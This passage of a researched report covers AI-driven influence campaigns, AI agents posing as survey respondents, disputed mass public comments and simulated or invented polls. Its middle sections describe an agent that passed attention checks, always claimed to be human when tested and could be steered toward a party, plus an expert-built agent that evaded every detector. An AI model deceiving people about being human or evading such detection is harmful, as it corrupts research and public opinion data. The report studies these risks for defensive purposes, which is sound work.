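Platforms also have a reason to act against swarms. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that platforms lose their business if too many people leave because they no longer believe they are talking to humans. Schroeder and colleagues expect companies to limit swarms to a tolerable level instead of eliminating them. This seems a fair guess about a company that cares mainly about revenue, but it means a swarm would have to stay fairly small or inconspicuous to remain on a platform.

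The premise also leaves out AI developers, who can detect campaigns too. OpenAI found the Burke Institute's posts through its own users' accounts and passed information to Meta, which then acted on Facebook and Instagram. Social networks see only the finished posts, but a developer can also see the instructions behind them, such as one to hide an operator's Russian origin. Developers can't see these instructions when operators run a model on their own computers.

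### Distribution and trust

Sceptics of the forecast mainly reply that distributing text has always been harder than producing it. In 2024, OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helps campaigns write more and translate better but doesn't solve the problem of distribution. Without a credible way to put content in front of people, he said, a campaign will struggle (Michigan Public, 2024). At that time, none of the campaigns OpenAI had disrupted relied on AI-generated content alone.

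The later cases largely support his view. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in about two and a half years. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI concluded that campaigns that get content into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. The Iranian operators tried both, and their articles received a higher rating than their comments. Both they and the Russian operators worked hard to gain trust that people already placed in someone else, such as an editor or a genuine researcher. OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

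A simulation by Truong and colleagues (2024), which Schroeder and colleagues cite, also suggests that access to an audience matters more than volume. It modelled how posts spread through a social network and compared several tactics that fake accounts might use. The most effective tactic for spreading low-quality content was infiltrating a community by getting real users to follow the accounts. Flooding the network with appealing posts made the damage worse.

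But this also partly supports the forecast. Schroeder and colleagues think that the agents in a swarm could join communities, take part in ordinary conversations and gradually gain followers, rather than simply post more. A campaign run by people has to pay someone to do this for a year, while AI could do it very cheaply. If so, distribution would still limit campaigns, but less than it does now.

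It is hard to say by how much. People have limited attention, and an invented farmer competes for it with real farmers and other swarms. If swarms became common, readers would probably become more suspicious of strangers, which would weaken the campaigns but also hurt real farmers with unusual opinions. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators might even welcome exposure, because the public would then trust less of what it reads.

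Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, which copies pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of websites. These sites are awkward to use and get few visitors, so they seem to be meant for the programs that collect training text for language models. The repetition would present a false consensus to a future model, which might then repeat the articles' claims to people who have never seen the sites. The poor design and low traffic are good evidence of this intention, but they don't show how much of the material models absorb.

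DiResta published her assessment on 5 October 2026, three days before OpenAI's report on the Iranian and Russian campaigns. She concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion. OpenAI's new cases add evidence that such campaigns can get into the press, but their effect on opinion remains as uncertain as before.

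### Campaigns that nobody has found

All of this evidence comes from exposed campaigns. Suppose 70 of 100 campaigns are clumsy and 30 are skilled, and investigators catch 60% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilled ones. They will have 42 clumsy campaigns and three skilled ones to study. About 93% of the campaigns they know of will be clumsy, compared with 70% of all campaigns, so they may overestimate how many covert campaigns are run by amateurs.

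Reports from AI companies can miss campaigns that use other models, because they cover people who used the companies' own models, often carelessly, as when the Russian operators had ChatGPT write up their staffing decisions. CyberScoop describes a Chinese operation that OpenAI learned about through a single ChatGPT account. The user uploaded reports indicating that the operation had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and its own locally run Chinese models. After ChatGPT refused a request concerning Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, the user returned weeks later with prompts suggesting that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI might not have learned of the operation if the user had used only the local models.

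Selection can also make campaigns look more impressive than they are. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and that these are not typical misuse. Companies have less reason to write at length about failed campaigns. The exposed campaigns could therefore be either more or less effective than average.

A campaign that reaches a very large audience has difficulty staying completely hidden, because the more people see a false story, the more likely someone is to check it. Hidden campaigns are therefore more likely to be in small communities, or to spread opinions that nobody can fact-check. But debunking a story does not necessarily reveal who started it. In March 2026, fact-checkers at Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. OpenAI did not publicly connect the video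 to the Russian campaign until October.

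## AI agents posing as survey respondents

Most people know that the comments under a news story are a poor guide to public opinion. They trust polls more because a pollster chooses whom to ask. Machine-written answers in a poll can therefore mislead people who would ignore online comments.

An AI survey agent may use the same model and persona prompt as a simulated respondent, but the researcher running the survey believes it is human. In silicon sampling, the researcher knows that a barley farmer is simulated and can check how closely her answers match those of real farmers. When an agent poses as that farmer in an ordinary survey, the researcher pays a dollar or two for the response and counts its support for a carbon tax as evidence about farmers.

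Unlike a silicon sample, which is useful only if its totals resemble the public's, an agent posing as a respondent succeeds as long as nobody discards its answers, however much they distort the survey's totals.

### An agent that passed the checks

One of survey companies' main defences against careless people and crude bots is the attention check, a question that anyone who reads it properly should get right. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI agent using OpenAI's o4-mini could pass such checks. For each survey, the agent received an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, and it kept a record of its earlier answers. A separate part of the program entered the answers, imitating how people use a computer.

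Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks, 300 times each, with a new persona every time. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When a question tested whether it was a person or a language model, it always answered as a person would. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but too hard for most people.

The agent's answers were mostly consistent with its personas. Those with higher incomes reported paying more rent, and an 88-year-old with three children reported spending no time at children's sports because hers had grown up. Its answers about American state capitals were less convincing, because it named 74.8% of them correctly, which is implausibly good for the general public. Westwood did not compare the agent's answers with those of a human sample, so the results show that it could pass the checks but not that it answered as the public would.

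The 99.8% figure also covers only the content of the agent's answers. To save time, Westwood generated them without running the part of the program that imitates human behaviour. He demonstrated the whole process separately, but the main trials do not show how often a survey platform would notice something odd about the way the answers were submitted.

In another test, Westwood told the agent to favour one party but still report its persona's party accurately. Without this instruction, 38.3% of the personas chose the Republican candidate for president in 2028. The share rose to 97.3% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the party mix would have seen nothing wrong. A full sample of such agents would give obviously implausible results, but a few dozen among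 a thousand real respondents might go unnoticed.

An agent can also distort a study without being told to. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. Among the agent's personas, 57% supported attacking a non-democracy and 23% supported attacking a democracy, a gap of 34 points. In an earlier study of real people, the gap was about nine points. If such agents made up 5% of an otherwise human sample, the measured gap would grow from nine points to just over ten.

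Westwood suggests that the agent worked out what the researchers expected and answered accordingly, and it did guess their hypothesis in over 84% of trials. But Bang and colleagues found that simulated respondents overreact to messages in general, so the agent may not have been following the hypothesis at all. Either way, researchers are less likely to question an error that supports their theory.

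### Why a few answers can change a poll

If 505 people in a poll choose candidate A and 495 choose candidate B, ten more answers for B would produce a tie, and eleven would put B ahead by 506 to 505. Reversing a lead of d answers takes d + 1 added answers for the trailing candidate. A two-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is 32 answers, so 33 would be enough to reverse it.

Westwood applied this reasoning to seven national polls, with an average of 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 added responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. Between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the poll's margin of error.

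The smaller numbers are less alarming than they sound. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a lead is about six points, so a one-point lead is almost no evidence of who is ahead, and reversing it would affect the headline more than the evidence. The larger numbers matter more, and they are still only about 3% to 6% of the average sample.

Averaging several polls doesn't cancel out the effect of agents that all favour the same candidate. Westwood also simulated a series of ten polls with samples of 1,500, five of which each included fewer than 30 biased responses from agents. These responses take up to two points off the lead in each affected poll and up to one point off the average lead, enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

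These calculations assume that the agents are already in the sample. But survey companies usually recruit from a panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, and invite only some of them each time. If a company invites one member in 100, someone would need about 1,100 accounts to expect eleven invitations to a particular poll.

### The dispute over what Westwood showed

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood's article and much of the related research confuse three things:

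- people who use a language model to help them answer, usually on open-ended questions
- agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link
- agents that operate inside a managed panel without human involvement

*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, argues that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey when given the link. A panel company can watch an account for months, check its devices and look for groups of accounts that behave alike, so an agent that passes one survey's checks would still have to build up a believable history. In the piece, Leib Litman, who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, compares completing a single survey to robbing a piggy bank, and getting past a panel company's checks to robbing a bank vault.

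They are right about what the experiment tested, and Westwood's article itself says that attackers would have to create accounts and get panels to select them. But a real panel member, who has already passed the identity checks and has a genuine history, can also give an agent the survey link. The agent then does not need to fake an identity or a history. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* treats AI help and full delegation as a continuum, and notes that agents can hand control back to a person when they meet an obstacle.

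Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the agent's answers but, to prevent misuse, withheld the scripts that submit them to a survey. Rothschild and colleagues' further complaint that he withheld his code is therefore only partly true. Outsiders can check how well the agent answers questions but not how convincingly it behaves on the survey page. Panel companies say this behaviour would reveal it as an AI.

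The letter discloses that Andrew Gordon, one of its authors, works for Prolific and that David Rothschild used to advise the company. Its authors submitted it on 27 February 2026 to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published Westwood's article. The journal rejected it on 22 May, and they then published it as submitted. The rejection is not much evidence against their argument.

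A related exchange shows how hard it is to identify agents in existing data. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that unusual patterns in response times in one of their Prolific datasets might have come from bots. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that unusual response times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but demonstrated that agents created by prompting alone could complete three typical behavioural tasks.

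### How common the agents are

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* is the largest study of how often AI agents take surveys. Its latest version covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Detected agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and at most 1% on every other platform.

Even the MTurk responses may not have come from language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. By contrast, the AI agents the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses looked more like those of the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for years.

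Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Gordon was the lead author. The company benefits from a finding that agents are rare on platforms like its own. In a validation test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 2%, so if the detector flags 1% or less of responses, those could all be false alarms. The test also doesn't show whether the detector would catch an AI system designed to avoid it.

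Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the detector. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invites Westwood to run his agent against the detector. The submission scripts are also private, so other researchers cannot test them against the detector.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published a more independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, in October 2026. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. They then took the five tests that people rarely failed but agents often failed, and used them on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents from each. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

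| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

These are not yet estimates of how many respondents were agents, because some people fail the tests too. If f is the share of respondents who fail, q is the share of humans who fail and s is the share of agents who fail, then the share of agents, p, is:

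p = (f − q) / (s − q)

The tests caught every agent that ran on general instructions. Assuming that they catch all agents and that 2.4% of honest people fail them, an estimated 3.7% of respondents on Prolific and 39.5% on MTurk were agents. But honest people may be more likely to paste text or look up answers at home than in a supervised room. If 6% of honest Prolific users failed the tests for such reasons, the platform's estimate would fall to zero. Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person.

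*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) therefore overstates the results by describing them as significant penetration by AI bots on all the major platforms. The evidence is much stronger for MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, than for the other platforms.

Both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on MTurk and few on Prolific, but their results differed more for the platforms in between. People who used AI to help them answer could explain much of this difference, because they might fail one of Zhang and colleagues' tests without triggering a detector designed to find automated programs. Prolific's study also used participants with high approval ratings, which may have excluded some of the worst accounts.

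Verasight's 8.6% figure also matters for the comparisons between simulated respondents and real survey answers, because several of those comparisons used the company's human samples. If some of the supposed humans were AI agents, the simulations may have looked more accurate than they were.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick published another estimate of AI contamination in PNAS in early 2026, with the words "real and substantial" in the title. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as an initial audit of one platform, with typing speed and pasting used to detect AI. Someone who copies an answer from a chatbot also pastes text, so these signs cannot reliably separate agents from people who have had help. Rothschild and colleagues add that the audit was published without its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis, and did not appear to use established methods of discouraging AI use. Its rate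 is therefore a weak basis for estimating how many respondents are agents.

Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that would avoid detection. Six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey were all caught. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey, was never caught. But this agent took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

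Westwood had estimated that an agent could complete a typical survey for about five cents and earn $1.50. The two cost estimates come from different agents and surveys, and much of the gap is probably the cost of avoiding tests that Westwood's agent did not face. The higher cost does not reassure Tchernichovski and Jacoby, because AI keeps getting cheaper. If that cost halved every year, it would fall below a dollar within three years.

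Losing five dollars per survey would not deter someone who wants to change a poll. Running 97 agents at $6.23 each would cost about $600, which is trivial for a political campaign or a government. The main obstacles would be getting enough accounts into the sample and learning the tests in advance.

Surveys open to anyone with a link lack the protection of a panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian survey that researchers shared through professional and social networks in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week, the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

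### People who use AI to answer

There is much more evidence of people using AI to help with answers than of agents taking whole surveys. Estimates vary with the task, platform and detection method.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about a third of Prolific workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Models summarise text quickly and well, so the figure is probably too high for ordinary surveys. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% gave answers that appeared to come from AI or another outside source.

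For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, although they could not confirm which answers AI had written. They found no AI agents completing the survey on their own. When they asked a separate group of 50 Prolific users not to use AI, they detected no use at all. However, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of workers used AI after being asked not to.

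Some respondents' use of language models may be harmless. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users described by Stanford's business school, about two-thirds said they had never used a language model for open-ended answers. Among those who had, the most common reason given was needing help expressing their thoughts. But if someone pastes in the question and submits the model's unedited answer, the researcher gets a model's response from a real person's account.

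AI help can also hide real effects. The keystroke study estimated that undetected cheating at the rate it found could shrink measured effects by 10% and increase the sample size needed by up to 30%. But in Westwood's experiment on military strikes, the agent exaggerated the effect. Researchers therefore can't correct for AI answers by assuming they always bias results in the same direction.

### What panels can do

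Westwood's capability test establishes that coherent answers and a perfect score on attention checks no longer show that a respondent is human. Success in one realistic survey is enough to establish this, but the test cannot measure how often people use such agents. Prevalence tests estimate how many detectable agents are on one platform at one time. They can miss the best agents, as Zhang and colleagues' seventh agent showed, and their results will go out of date as models and platforms change.

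Panel companies have responded with more checks on their members. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), describes the company's identity verification, more than 50 checks on new participants and a bot detector that runs throughout a survey. Prolific also promises to refund twice the cost of a response, but only if an AI agent is detected. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that nobody has independently tested the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to defeat them.

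Identity checks are probably most useful against someone who wants to influence a poll. Eleven coordinated agents need eleven accounts in the sample, and many more on the panel. If each account requires a different person's identity document, one operator can't easily create them all. But an operator can buy or borrow identities. Litman found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook, and his research suggests that many supposed bots were people overseas pretending to be Americans.

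The same checks do little to stop a genuine member from handing surveys to an agent, because they confirm only who owns the account. Such a member usually wants the payment and has no reason to make the agent favour a candidate. The damage is more likely to come from the model's response patterns and biases, repeated across many surveys.

Stricter checks could monitor respondents throughout the survey, for example with cameras or eye-tracking. Tchernichovski and Jacoby think a reliable solution may need physical evidence of this kind, but warn that collecting it would drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid surveillance. Without these people, a poll could misrepresent the public even if no agents took part.

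Probability-based panels avoid part of the problem because people cannot volunteer for them. The company running the panel selects people at random, often from a list of addresses, and invites only them. Someone with a thousand AI agents cannot enrol them without controlling the selected households. Westwood thinks surveys recruited this way are probably immune to the attack on polls. *Public opinion trends in American society* also describes the threat as much greater when an AI agent can sign itself up.

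An invited person can still ask a chatbot for help with an online questionnaire, so random selection doesn't guarantee human answers. Face-to-face interviews nearly guarantee them but cost far more. Many people also decline invitations to probability-based surveys, which can bias the results in other ways.

Companies that sell these alternatives have commercial interests too. Dutwin, who runs AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel that competes with volunteer panels, notes in *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research* (2026) that the main volunteer panels quickly assured customers that AI fraud might be a problem for other panels but not for their own.

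Random selection is probably worth the extra cost for an important political poll. For a small experiment, a well-monitored volunteer panel with independent detection tests may be good enough, especially if the researchers repeat the analysis without the suspicious responses. Zhang and colleagues did this with a question about whether using AI to complete surveys is ethical. MTurk respondents rated it as much more acceptable than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

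## Disputed public comments and simulated polls reported as real

Public consultations usually accept comments from anyone, whereas survey panels at least try to check who their members are. The officials who read the comments often can't tell who wrote them.

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to reduce sales of gas heaters. The district regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten. Three people later told the district that they knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. But nobody has established how many of the comments were false, whether AI wrote any of them, or whether the comments changed the result of the vote.

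### The campaign against the gas heater rules

Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have encouraged manufacturers to make electric heat pumps 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The rules would not have banned gas heaters. The district estimated that the cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives.

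Nobody disputes that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He hired CiviClick, which sells software for advocacy campaigns, and took credit for the result in a sponsored magazine article. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid for the campaign.

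CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about one comment for every 25 people contacted would have been enough to reach 20,000. That rate is plausible for people already on such a list, so the number of comments alone is not evidence of fraud.

The district's staff had other reasons to be suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weaker evidence than it seems, because software that sends letters for its users might use one address with their permission.

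The staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a comment and three said they had no knowledge of one.

Five replies cannot show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the share of false comments could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They were probably not a random sample, since someone who discovers a forged comment may be more eager to reply than someone who wrote a real one. Any number of the 167 people who didn't reply could have sent the comments in their names, so the false share among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. The district called the result inconclusive.

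### Whether AI wrote the comments

People suspect that AI wrote the comments mainly because CiviClick has advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology carries the Los Angeles Times investigation under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the text acknowledges that it is not clear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger later told the newspaper and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages.

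The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, does not believe the denial. Its press release, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, describes all 20,000 comments as AI-generated. An "astroturf" campaign is one that imitates a spontaneous grassroots campaign. The district has not concluded that the comments were AI-generated. The three disowned comments are not evidence for it either, because a firm can use someone's name without permission whether a person or a model wrote the comment.

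### Whether the comments changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the comments had almost certainly influenced the board, but the district's spokeswoman could not say whether they had. The board also faced other pressure. According to Klink, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The federal prosecutor for the area had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the board's meeting to support or oppose the rules.

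With the same twelve members voting, the comments decided the outcome only if at least two of the seven opponents would otherwise have supported the rules. That may have happened, but this is an inference from the unusual number of comments and the opinions of people who watched the process.

### Calls for an investigation

Campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials made a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys. Takemura found around then that no formal investigation had begun. In June, Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* still mentioned only calls for an investigation. The district was considering requiring commenters to verify that they are human.

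Similar complaints arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a group organised by the Bay Area Council used a platform called Speak4 to send emails to the regional air regulator during a debate about pollution rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had not sent the emails under their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis, called his letter forged. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but this does not show that AI wrote these emails.

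In North Carolina, CiviClick helped produce mass emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents, who had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. This is good evidence that some of the emails were false, but as in California, it doesn't reliably show how many.

### Four kinds of comment

In judging these campaigns, it is more useful to ask whether a real person holds the opinion and agreed to send it than whether AI wrote it. News stories often use "AI-generated" and "fake" as if they meant the same thing.

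| Comment | Does a real person hold this opinion? | Did they agree to send it? |
|---|---|---|
| A letter someone wrote with AI | Yes | Yes |
| A form letter sent with consent | Yes | Yes |
| A letter that uses a real name without consent | Unknown | No |
| A letter from an invented person | No | There is nobody to ask |

If a real barley farmer signs a letter supporting a carbon tax, an official can fairly count her as a supporter, even if a model put her views into words or 500 other farmers signed the same form letter. If a campaign uses her name without asking, the letter doesn't show whether she supports the tax, opposes it or has no opinion. If she does not exist, the letter is persona text used as synthetic opinion.

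Letters sent with consent can still mislead officials about how much people care. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, points out that officials have treated the effort of commenting as a sign that an issue matters to someone. A form letter takes little effort, but officials can recognise one because hundreds of copies have the same wording. A model can reword the letter for every sender, so that 500 people who only clicked a button each appear to have written their own. Planning Magazine also describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then sends it to every project under review. The official responsible for each project may think that the objector has studied it and found fault with it.

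It can also be hard to tell whether someone consented. A person might agree to support a campaign without seeing the letter it then sends in their name. The district's staff rightly asked people whether they had written the letter or authorised someone else to write it for them, but some may have forgotten clicking a button. "No knowledge of the letter" is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but not proof of forgery.

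Contacting the supposed senders works best against the unauthorised use of real names, because those people can object. An invented resident will never reply, but in Southern California, 167 of the 172 people the district contacted did not reply either. The disowned comments in all three places carried real people's names, so these cases do not document any invented residents, though they do not rule them out.

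### The Aaru findings

Commenters choose to take part in a consultation, so even honest comments may not represent the public. Polls are meant to represent the public, but in March 2026 Axios reported findings about what "a majority of people" thought. Those findings came from a simulation in which nobody had answered any questions.

Heartland Forward, a non-profit in Arkansas, had commissioned the research for a campaign to reduce deaths related to pregnancy and childbirth. Aaru, a start-up that simulates populations with AI, did the work. On 19 March, Heartland Forward (2026) announced that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. A note near the end of the press release described the method as "simulation-based polling", but also said it involved "surveying general-population adults", which most readers would take to mean real people.

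Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which gives the fuller results, refers throughout to "Americans" and "respondents". It explains only near the end that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. It also claims there that this approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias. The comparisons of simulated respondents with real survey answers give good reason to doubt that.

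Axios published its story, *Olivia Walton: States must lead on maternal health crisis* (2026), on the same day. The current version attributes the findings to "Aaru, an AI simulation research firm", a description that Axios added after publication, according to an editor's note. Weatherby and Recht's *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* and Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* both criticised the original version for omitting it.

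The correction explains what kind of company Aaru is but not that all of the respondents were simulated, and the sentence still says that the findings "show that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Aaru's majorities were also very small, at 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so an error of three points could have turned both into minorities. Verasight's best simulation was off by an average of 6.6 points. Aaru uses a different system, which may be more accurate, but 52% in a simulation is not enough to establish that most people trust either group. Heartland Forward's results also concern trust in physicians and nurses as sources of information on this issue, which may not be the same as trust in one's own doctor.

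On 31 March, a second story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), repeated the 88% figure as a finding about Americans and attributed it to the non-profit. The story did not mention Aaru or that the figure came from a model simulation.

Heartland Forward's press release states that nearly 60% of Americans "report direct or secondhand experience" of complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Aaru simulated the respondents, so they had no such experiences to report. The figure may be a good estimate of how common these experiences are, but the reports are invented, like the farmer's testimony.

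In July, the same campaign commissioned a poll of real people. Axios' *Poll: Americans find common ground on moms and babies* (2026) gives the sample (1,001 registered voters), the dates and the margin of error. The poll found that 77% thought maternal health in America needed to improve and that 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. Aaru had also found broad support for action, with 75% to 80% in favour of three policies, so the simulation may have been roughly right about public opinion. But the questions were different, so the later poll is not a test of Aaru's accuracy. The earlier story would also have been misleading even if every percentage had been correct.

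FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) describes the Aaru poll as one of two simulated polls released within about a week. FiftyPlusOne, which combines polls into averages, refuses to include any poll with simulated respondents. Its main reason is that polls are a way of listening to people, while a simulation predicts what they would say. It also warns of a loop in which simulations learn from polls that contain simulated answers, until the averages reflect little of what the public thinks.

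### Polls with no data behind them

Weatherby and Recht call Aaru's findings "made up", but that description fits the polls that Median Strategies published in August 2026 much better, because Median invented its numbers. Aaru had a method, though its results were uncertain, and Heartland Forward disclosed it, though inconspicuously.

Median published at least three polls:

- In Los Angeles, it had the mayor, Karen Bass, nearly 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman. (Raman also sits on the air district's board, where she had argued for the gas heater rules.)
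- In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, it had Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who went on to win by half a point.
- In Nevada, it had the governor, Joe Lombardo, five points ahead.

Bass shared the Los Angeles poll as a sign that her campaign was gaining momentum, and the California Post reported it. The poll also fooled several local television and radio stations, according to Mountain View Voice's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026). Median withdrew its polls on 17 August, after a Los Angeles Times reporter started asking questions. It described the project as a "short-term social experiment".

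Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) discusses Median alongside deepfakes and other AI-made content, but does not report that AI produced the polls. The Guardian identified Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old who had recently finished college, as the person behind the polls. According to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*, Prakash told the newspaper that he worked alone and built the website with AI. There is no evidence that a language model generated the figures or simulated any voters. AAPOR (2026), the main American association of survey researchers, said only that the responses "were simply made up".

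AI was probably more useful for making a new organisation look established than for producing the numbers, since a person can easily invent a 12-point lead without a language model. Prakash concluded that a fake poll spreads easily "if you just make it look a bit pretty".

Simple checks stopped the polls from spreading further. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, report that The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne asked Median for basic information and left its polls out of their databases when they received no answer. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, said she might have accepted the polls if Median had given plausible answers.

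The New York Times had been citing another firm, Wedgewood Polls, since June, and used about 15 of its surveys before the firm admitted in October that it had fabricated its data. Greene (2026), in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates*, reports that Wedgewood had answered the newspaper's questions about its staff, methods and funding. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, add that one of the two people Wedgewood named had real experience in the industry, and that the firm later sent Radcliffe and colleagues fraudulent raw data. The firm also took money from donors to pay for polls. It is unclear whether Wedgewood used AI to produce any of its data.

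Wedgewood and Median both presented their deception as a test of how well journalists check polls. Median's fake polls show that unchecked numbers can spread within days, but not that the numbers changed any votes. Other observers already considered Hong the favourite in Wisconsin, so her unexpected defeat can't be used to judge the fake poll's effect. The clearest measured reaction was in the betting markets, where the price of a bet on Bass rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes.

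### How opinions become numbers

In all of these cases, officials or journalists treated expressions of opinion as evidence of how many people held that opinion. This works only if each expression comes from a real person. If the number is supposed to describe the public, those people must also be reasonably typical of it.

The comments to the air district would not have met the second condition even if all had been genuine. Twenty thousand people are about 0.1% of the district's population, and a campaign against the rules had recruited them. Their comments could have shown that many people were willing to submit an objection, but not that most residents opposed the rules.

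Repetition makes the mistake harder to notice. Bass's campaign defended its use of the Median poll by saying that several news outlets had reported it, but those reports all relied on the same invented survey, so they were not independent evidence. The 88% figure likewise appeared in a press release, a results document and a news story, all of which depended on one simulation.

Officials can avoid some of the harm by considering the arguments in comments instead of counting the comments. Many opponents of the gas heater rules worried about the cost of upgrading their homes for electric appliances. The district could check that concern and respond to it without knowing who had raised it. However, elected officials also have a legitimate interest in how many of their constituents are worried, which they cannot learn from the arguments alone. Cabaldon asks how a mayor or senator can know "what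 really matters to the public anymore".

False comments also make real ones easier to dismiss. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who campaigned for the heater rules, warns that AI comments will make all comments less credible, and that the checks agencies add in response will discourage people from taking part. At least two people who wrote to the air district meant what they sent, and thousands more may have. Their letters are now part of a collection that headlines describe as AI-generated.

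## Rules and safeguards against concealed persona text

AI companies have the earliest chance to stop concealed persona text because they usually receive the request to write it. Governments, platforms and officials can act only on text that someone has published or submitted.

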